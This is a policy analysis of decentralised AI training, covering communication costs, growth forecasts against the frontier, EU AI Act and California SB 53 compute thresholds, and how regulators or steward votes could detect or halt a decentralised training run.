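A typical layer has 12 × width² parameters. Suppose each machine holds one layer, does 12 trillion operations per second in practice, and uploads at 60 megabits per second. With a width of 4,096, the computation takes 0.1 milliseconds per token, while sending 16-bit results forwards and corrections back takes 2.2 milliseconds. Doubling the width quadruples the computation time to 0.4 milliseconds but only doubles the sending time to 4.4 milliseconds. A wider model therefore leaves the machine idle for a smaller share of the time, though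 in this example it still spends most of its time waiting.

Pluralis shrinks the messages by training the model so that its intermediate results vary in only a limited number of ways, which a much shorter list of numbers can describe. Epoch AI reports that this makes the messages up to a hundred times smaller. In the example with the wider model, sending would then take 0.044 milliseconds, about a ninth as long as the work. Pluralis has trained a model of 8 billion parameters this way, and one of 7.5 billion on a volunteer network. Both are smaller than INTELLECT-1, but the volunteers did not each need a server that could hold the entire model.

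A chain also stalls when one machine switches off, until a spare with the same layers takes over. Some projects instead split a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its parts, called experts, on any token. Different machines can then hold different experts.

Splitting a model also changes who controls it. A DiLoCo contributor who falls out with the organisers can leave with a complete copy of the weights, but a volunteer who holds only three of eighty layers has nothing usable and so depends more on the organisers' promise to publish the result.

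### Offers to gamers

*Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) describes a patent for training AI on idle gaming PCs, possibly in return for rewards. The article raises concerns about privacy, security and damage to people's hardware. Microsoft may never build the system. If it did, gamers would be lending their graphics cards to one of the five hyperscalers, adding to its computing power without gaining any say over the model.

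Start-ups are already trying to rent idle gaming PCs to run finished models, though not to train new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* calls their profitability unproven. A rough calculation shows a thin margin. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a powerful gaming card from 2020, does about 70 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 7% as many as an H100. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the gaming card's work is worth at most 14 cents an hour. The card draws about 350 watts, which costs 6 cents an hour at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. That leaves 8 cents for the owner, the start-up and wear on the machine. For training, a sixfold loss would cut the value of the work to just over 2 cents an hour, less than the cost of the electricity. People who join for money will mind paying the difference, though volunteers may not.

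Payment can still attract a lot of hardware if the money comes from somewhere else. Uko (2026), in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*, reported on Pearl, a cryptocurrency whose miners earn coins for the kind of arithmetic that AI uses. By one study's estimate, the network had the computing power of 320,000 RTX 3090-class cards, or about 22 exaFLOP per second, nine times Folding@home's announced peak. The study found that the network did no useful AI work. The cards were multiplying random numbers, because Pearl's software doesn't check whether the arithmetic comes from a real model. Covenant AI's Gauntlet tests whether each update improves the model, which is slower and harder but pays people for training.

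### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI asked whether decentralised runs of any kind, on home computers or rented servers, could catch up with the frontier. The largest had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier runs. But decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold every year:

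years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5) = log(1,000) ÷ log(4) ≈ 5

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, which means the middle of 2031.

Such fast growth may not last, so Epoch AI also looked at how large a network could plausibly become, using Folding@home as one comparison. At 2.43 exaFLOP per second, Folding@home would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the training compute of GPT-4 and other models of its generation. This generously assumes that every operation counts towards training, but the volunteers' hardware in 2020 was also old. If 280,000 people joined today with gaming cards capable of 40 trillion operations per second, and training ran at 30% of that speed around the clock, they would reach 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A sixfold loss from training separately would reduce this to the equivalent of about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat less than the first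 version of Apertus used.

The other comparison was Bitcoin, whose participants run about $30 billion worth of equipment. This shows how much people will invest in a network that pays them, although Bitcoin chips are built for a different calculation and could not train AI. The same money would buy a data centre drawing about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The two comparisons suggest that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and that their fast growth could last another three to six years. Epoch AI concluded that these networks were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

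Decentralised training has fallen well behind the trend in the year since then. Another twentyfold increase would have meant a decentralised run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by now. Covenant-72B, which came out in March 2026, used 4.8 × 10²³, no more than the largest runs Epoch AI had already counted. The developers of the newest frontier models have not disclosed their training compute, but a year of fivefold growth from Grok 4's level would put the frontier at about 2.5 × 10²⁷. Unless somebody has finished a much larger decentralised run since March, the gap is now about 5,000-fold. Even if decentralised training returned to growing 20 times a year, catching up would take a little over six years, until early 2033. The frontier would also already be close to the limit that Epoch AI drew from Bitcoin.

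### The case for optimism

Jake Brukhman argues in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) that people who see AI as a contest between the United States and China are missing a third competitor that is catching up. He founded CoinFund, a cryptocurrency investment firm that has backed both Prime Intellect and Pluralis, so he stands to gain if investors and governments believe him. Gensyn, which sells decentralised training, uses Folding@home's 2020 record in *GPT@home* to argue that the future of training is decentralised.

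Epoch AI, which has no such stake, agrees with part of their case. It thinks slow connections are unlikely to limit decentralised training any time soon. It also points out that idle AI chips in data centres are a much better source of spare computing than home PCs. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips in late 2025, with less than 2% of them in any single data centre, and many probably sit idle for long periods. A project that could borrow 1% of them would have the equivalent of 157,000 H100s, several hundred times the computing power that trained Covenant-72B. But most of those chips belong to the hyperscalers, which have little reason to lend them to a competitor.

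Epoch AI also expects better chips and more efficient training methods to keep decentralised models from falling very far behind in ability, even if they never match frontier models in training compute. Those improvements would let a volunteer project train a more useful model on the same number of home computers, although the leading companies can use the same improvements.

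## Regulating and stopping decentralised training

If a decentralised network trained a dangerous model, someone acting for the public would need to be able to stop it. The two safeguards conflict here, because public oversight requires someone who can carry out an order to stop, while decentralisation aims to give nobody that much control. How serious the conflict is depends on how large the training runs become, and size is also the measure used in the main laws on frontier AI.

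### Why regulators count compute

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), governments regulate computing power because it is easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Few factories make advanced chips, so governments can restrict who gets the chips. Lawmakers can also write a FLOP count into a rule as a rough proxy for what a model can do.

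A run on scattered machines is much harder to see from outside. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 draws more than a gigawatt. Each peer in the Covenant-72B run was expected to have a server with eight B200 chips, which draws perhaps 14 kilowatts, about as much as two home car chargers. A round had seventeen peers on average, and their servers would together draw about a quarter of a megawatt, spread across many places.

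But a network that is open to strangers can hardly be secret, because it has to advertise for contributors. A regulator could have found Covenant-72B by reading about it online. For open networks, knowing how to respond to a training run is harder than finding it.

### The thresholds in force

The European Union's AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The EU's Court of Justice could overrule this working rule. The Act itself presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

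| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³ (EU, general-purpose)? | Above 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk)? | Above 10²⁶ (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | No | No | No |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Apertus 1.5 (70B) | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Epoch AI estimates that even a model as strong as Kimi K2.5 falls below the compute threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can still designate such a model if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Distillation makes compute an even less reliable measure of a model's abilities, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's unpublished answers must count the compute that generated those answers, but not the compute that trained the stronger model.

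The EU threshold dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's plans for the year, but the Commission does not seem to have changed it by early December. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force in July 2026, mainly affected other parts of the Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI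 and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

California's figure also appears to be unchanged. On signing SB 53, the Governor of California (2025) announced that the state's technology department would recommend updates every year. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

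### What Covenant-72B's developer owes

Covenant-72B's training compute, 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, is too low to create any duties under SB 53. In the EU, Covenant-72B counts as a general-purpose model, so its provider has to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists three more duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and, for providers outside the EU, appointing a representative there.

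A provider is exempt from those three duties if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, explains the model's design and use, and doesn't make money from access. Covenant AI probably qualifies because, although it paid contributors in tokens, the forms of monetisation in the guidelines are ways of charging or exploiting users. The exemption suits a university or a hobbyist, but for a decentralised network it also removes the one person in Europe whom a regulator could easily contact.

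A decentralised training run can have an identifiable provider even when its contributors are anonymous. When many people develop a model for a collaborative project, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider, though the project itself may be the provider instead. If a developer uploads its model to an online library, the developer remains responsible, not the library. Covenant AI coordinated the run and published the resulting model, so it is very likely the provider, even if it never learned who the contributors were.

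Dividing the work among peers doesn't lower the compute count either. When a developer makes a model by averaging several sets of weights, the guidelines require adding up the compute used to produce all of them. If 17 peers had shared the Covenant-72B run equally, each would have done about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is below even the lowest threshold. The model's compute count would still have been the full 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

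Teutonic, the contest that replaced Covenant AI's project on Bittensor, is a harder case. Each contestant trains the last winner's version a little further. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another party's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. A model could therefore grow through many small additions without any contestant becoming its provider. The Commission could argue that whoever runs the contest is having a model developed and is its provider throughout.

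Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, request a model's recall from the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company as small as Covenant AI, the limit would be €15 million, more than the roughly $10 million its founder raised by selling the company's tokens. But the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and it will probably concentrate on much larger developers.

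### When a network would pass the higher thresholds

If decentralised runs returned to growing 20 times a year, starting from Covenant-72B's level,

years to reach a threshold = log(threshold ÷ 4.8 × 10²³) ÷ log(20)

which gives 1.0 year for 10²⁵ FLOP and 1.8 years for 10²⁶. Counting from March 2026, a network would pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold in spring 2027 and California's around the end of that year. With fivefold growth, the rate of frontier models, it would take 1.9 and 3.3 years.

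The cost of large runs could slow decentralised training. Covenant-72B took about 295,000 chip-hours. At the same efficiency, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 6 million chip-hours and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about 61 million. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, those runs would cost $12 million and $120 million. Peers who expect payment in tokens will supply that much computing power only if the tokens hold their value, and the price of Bittensor's currency fell by more than a fifth after Covenant AI left.

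Memory is another obstacle. With 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model of about 290 billion parameters. A peer holding a full copy would need about 5,800 gigabytes of memory, four times as much as for Covenant-72B. The organisers could split the model between machines, but nobody has shown that this works over the internet at close to that size. Companies that can rent a cluster may also stop using decentralised training, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-3.

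A network that passed 10²⁵ FLOP would lose the open-source exemption and take on duties that fit it badly. Its provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would pass the threshold. This is manageable because the coordinator chooses the model's size and the amount of training text, which determine the total compute regardless of how many peers join. The provider would also have to protect the model from theft, but in a run like Covenant-72B every peer holds a complete copy from the day it joins. Because a permissionless network gives strangers the weights during training, its organisers could not wait to test the finished model before release, as a company can. They would have to test it repeatedly during training and be ready to stop.

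California's law would require less of such a network. Every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. Only "large" developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The revenue cutoff for a "large" developer is $500 million a year, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. A network that gives its model away might never earn that much, however capable the model became.

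### Spread, shutdown and divided runs

Kryś and colleagues worry that decentralised training will help spread advanced capabilities, especially if companies stop publishing their models' weights. At the moment it adds very little, because anyone can download models far better than Covenant-72B. The worry would become more serious if companies stopped releasing such models while the decentralised networks kept improving.

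They also expect shutting a model down to become harder. A model can still be stopped after its weights are published, they argue, because running it for many people takes specialised hardware, usually in data centres that a government can find. If peers could train and run models directly with one another, governments might have no such place to intervene. That is a long way off for the largest models, which run very slowly when split across home computers.

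Another concern, which has less to do with open networks, is that a single organisation could secretly divide a training run among several cloud companies, so that none of them saw anything large enough to report. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", and Ansari compares it to the way money launderers split up payments to avoid reporting rules. Low-communication training makes this tactic more practical. The EU would still count the run's total compute, but only if it learned that the parts belonged together.

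Cloud companies could track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. They would also have to compare records, which raises problems of privacy and commercial secrecy. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But those customers were not trying to hide, and accuracy falls when a training run is spread over several providers. Kryś and colleagues think that work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly.

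### What hardware controls can still do

Low-communication methods let a training run use chips in more places, but do not reduce the number it needs. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the large companies to stay ahead and export controls to remain useful. A country that cannot buy B200s cannot contribute them to a run, although people there can still download the finished model. Kryś and colleagues suggest that controls could also cover the networking equipment inside servers and chips' memory speed, both of which matter for training at scale.

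Ansari examines 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rates how close each is to practical use. The last column of the table below applies some of them to a training run like Covenant-72B.

| Method | Readiness, according to Ansari | Effect on a decentralised run |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | Reveal rented servers, but not ones that peers own |
| Suspending cloud customers | Usable now | Removes peers who rent, until they find another provider |
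| Export controls on chips | Usable now | Limit where new peers can come from |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near term | Put names to peers who rent |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | Could add up a run across many owners |
| Off-switches in chips | Needs research | Could stop peers anywhere, if they have the new chips |
| Limits on networking built into chips | Speculative | Little, because peers exchange so little data |

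The methods available now work mostly through large companies. Regulating chips in people's homes would require new chip designs that do not exist yet. One estimate in Ansari's survey is that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. By then, other countries may be making their own advanced chips, which would leave today's chip-producing states with less power to insist on the new designs. Ansari thinks that if decentralised training keeps scaling, regulators could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training runs.

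This also affects Buterin's proposed worldwide brake, under which AI chips would stop unless three international bodies signed a weekly permit. Ansari rates off-switches as needing research, and rates shared control of training by several parties as speculative, with no prototype. Many countries would also object to foreigners being able to switch off their computers.

### Who could receive an order to stop

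Until regulators can enforce rules through the chips themselves, they have to act through people and companies, and current networks have plenty of suitable ones. INTELLECT-1 and CrowdGPT each depended on a single organiser. Covenant-72B is the largest permissionless run so far, and a government could have stopped it in several ways.

The quickest way to stop the training run would probably have been to send an order to Cloudflare, which stored the peers' updates, and then to any company they moved to. Cloud companies routinely suspend customers who break their rules, so this would require few new procedures.

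A validator has more direct control. In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, the validator with the most staked tokens decided whose updates counted. Lawmakers could reasonably require a validator with that much power to keep records, run safety tests and halt a run when ordered to. It would be harder to justify holding every small validator liable for what the finished model does, because most of them only score samples of other people's work. It would also be harder to justify holding each peer liable for all the harm a model caused, because careful people would stop contributing and the remaining peers would be mostly those who expected never to be identified.

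Payments are another point of control. A court could have ordered Bittensor's three keyholders to approve an upgrade that ended payments for a dangerous training run. Peers who had to pay for servers would soon have left. Such an order would be riskier for everyone else on the network, because the same keys govern all the other subnets.

Model libraries and hosting companies become involved after a model has been trained. A library can delete a model file but not the copies people have already made. Companies that run very large models for customers are easier to regulate because they need expensive hardware and their customers know where to find them.

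The EU guidelines do not cover who would be liable if a network's model did serious harm. It would make sense to hold whoever controls the training run responsible. Covenant AI chose the data and ran the schedule, so it could have prevented more harm than any peer. If a future network had no such coordinator, lawmakers could require any run planned to exceed a threshold to have a named party able to halt it, and forbid cloud companies and token exchanges from serving runs without one. This would bring back some central control, and some projects would move to countries without the rule.

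Stopping an organiser doesn't necessarily stop a network. Steeves had training running again within days of Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor, but the network had lost most of its ability to train a large model. The model it resumed with was about one eightieth the size of Covenant-72B.

### Can a network be stoppable and still resist capture?

A network's software could also include a stopping rule. For example, the validators might refuse to start another round if the model failed a safety test, or if enough independent stewards voted to stop. But a government or company could use the same rule to shut down a harmless competitor.

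How many votes it takes makes a large difference. Suppose there are five stewards. Each has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure to stop a harmless run, and a 10% chance of failing to act when a run is really dangerous. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Votes needed to stop | Chance of stopping a harmless run | Chance of failing to stop a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
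| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

With a majority rule, the group makes either mistake less than a tenth as often as a single steward would. A network can therefore be stoppable without any one person having the power to stop it. This depends on the stewards being independent, but five people in one country might all receive the same court order. Bittensor's three keys offered little such protection because all three belonged to one foundation.

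People who disagreed with a decision to stop could copy the software and continue the training run. A stopping rule can't prevent this, but they would need new peers, storage and money, and a large run requires a lot of all three. The rule would therefore be weakest for small models, which are also the least dangerous.

Stopping a run also does not remove the model from people who already have it. In a run like Covenant-72B, every peer keeps the latest version, so a government that gained control of the stewards could prevent a better model but could not withdraw the existing one. A vote to stop would therefore come too late if the latest version were already dangerous, so the stewards would have to act on earlier warning signs. If a network instead split the model between machines, whoever stopped it could keep the model from everyone. Such a network would be safer in an emergency but would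 offer weaker protection against anyone trying to monopolise AI.
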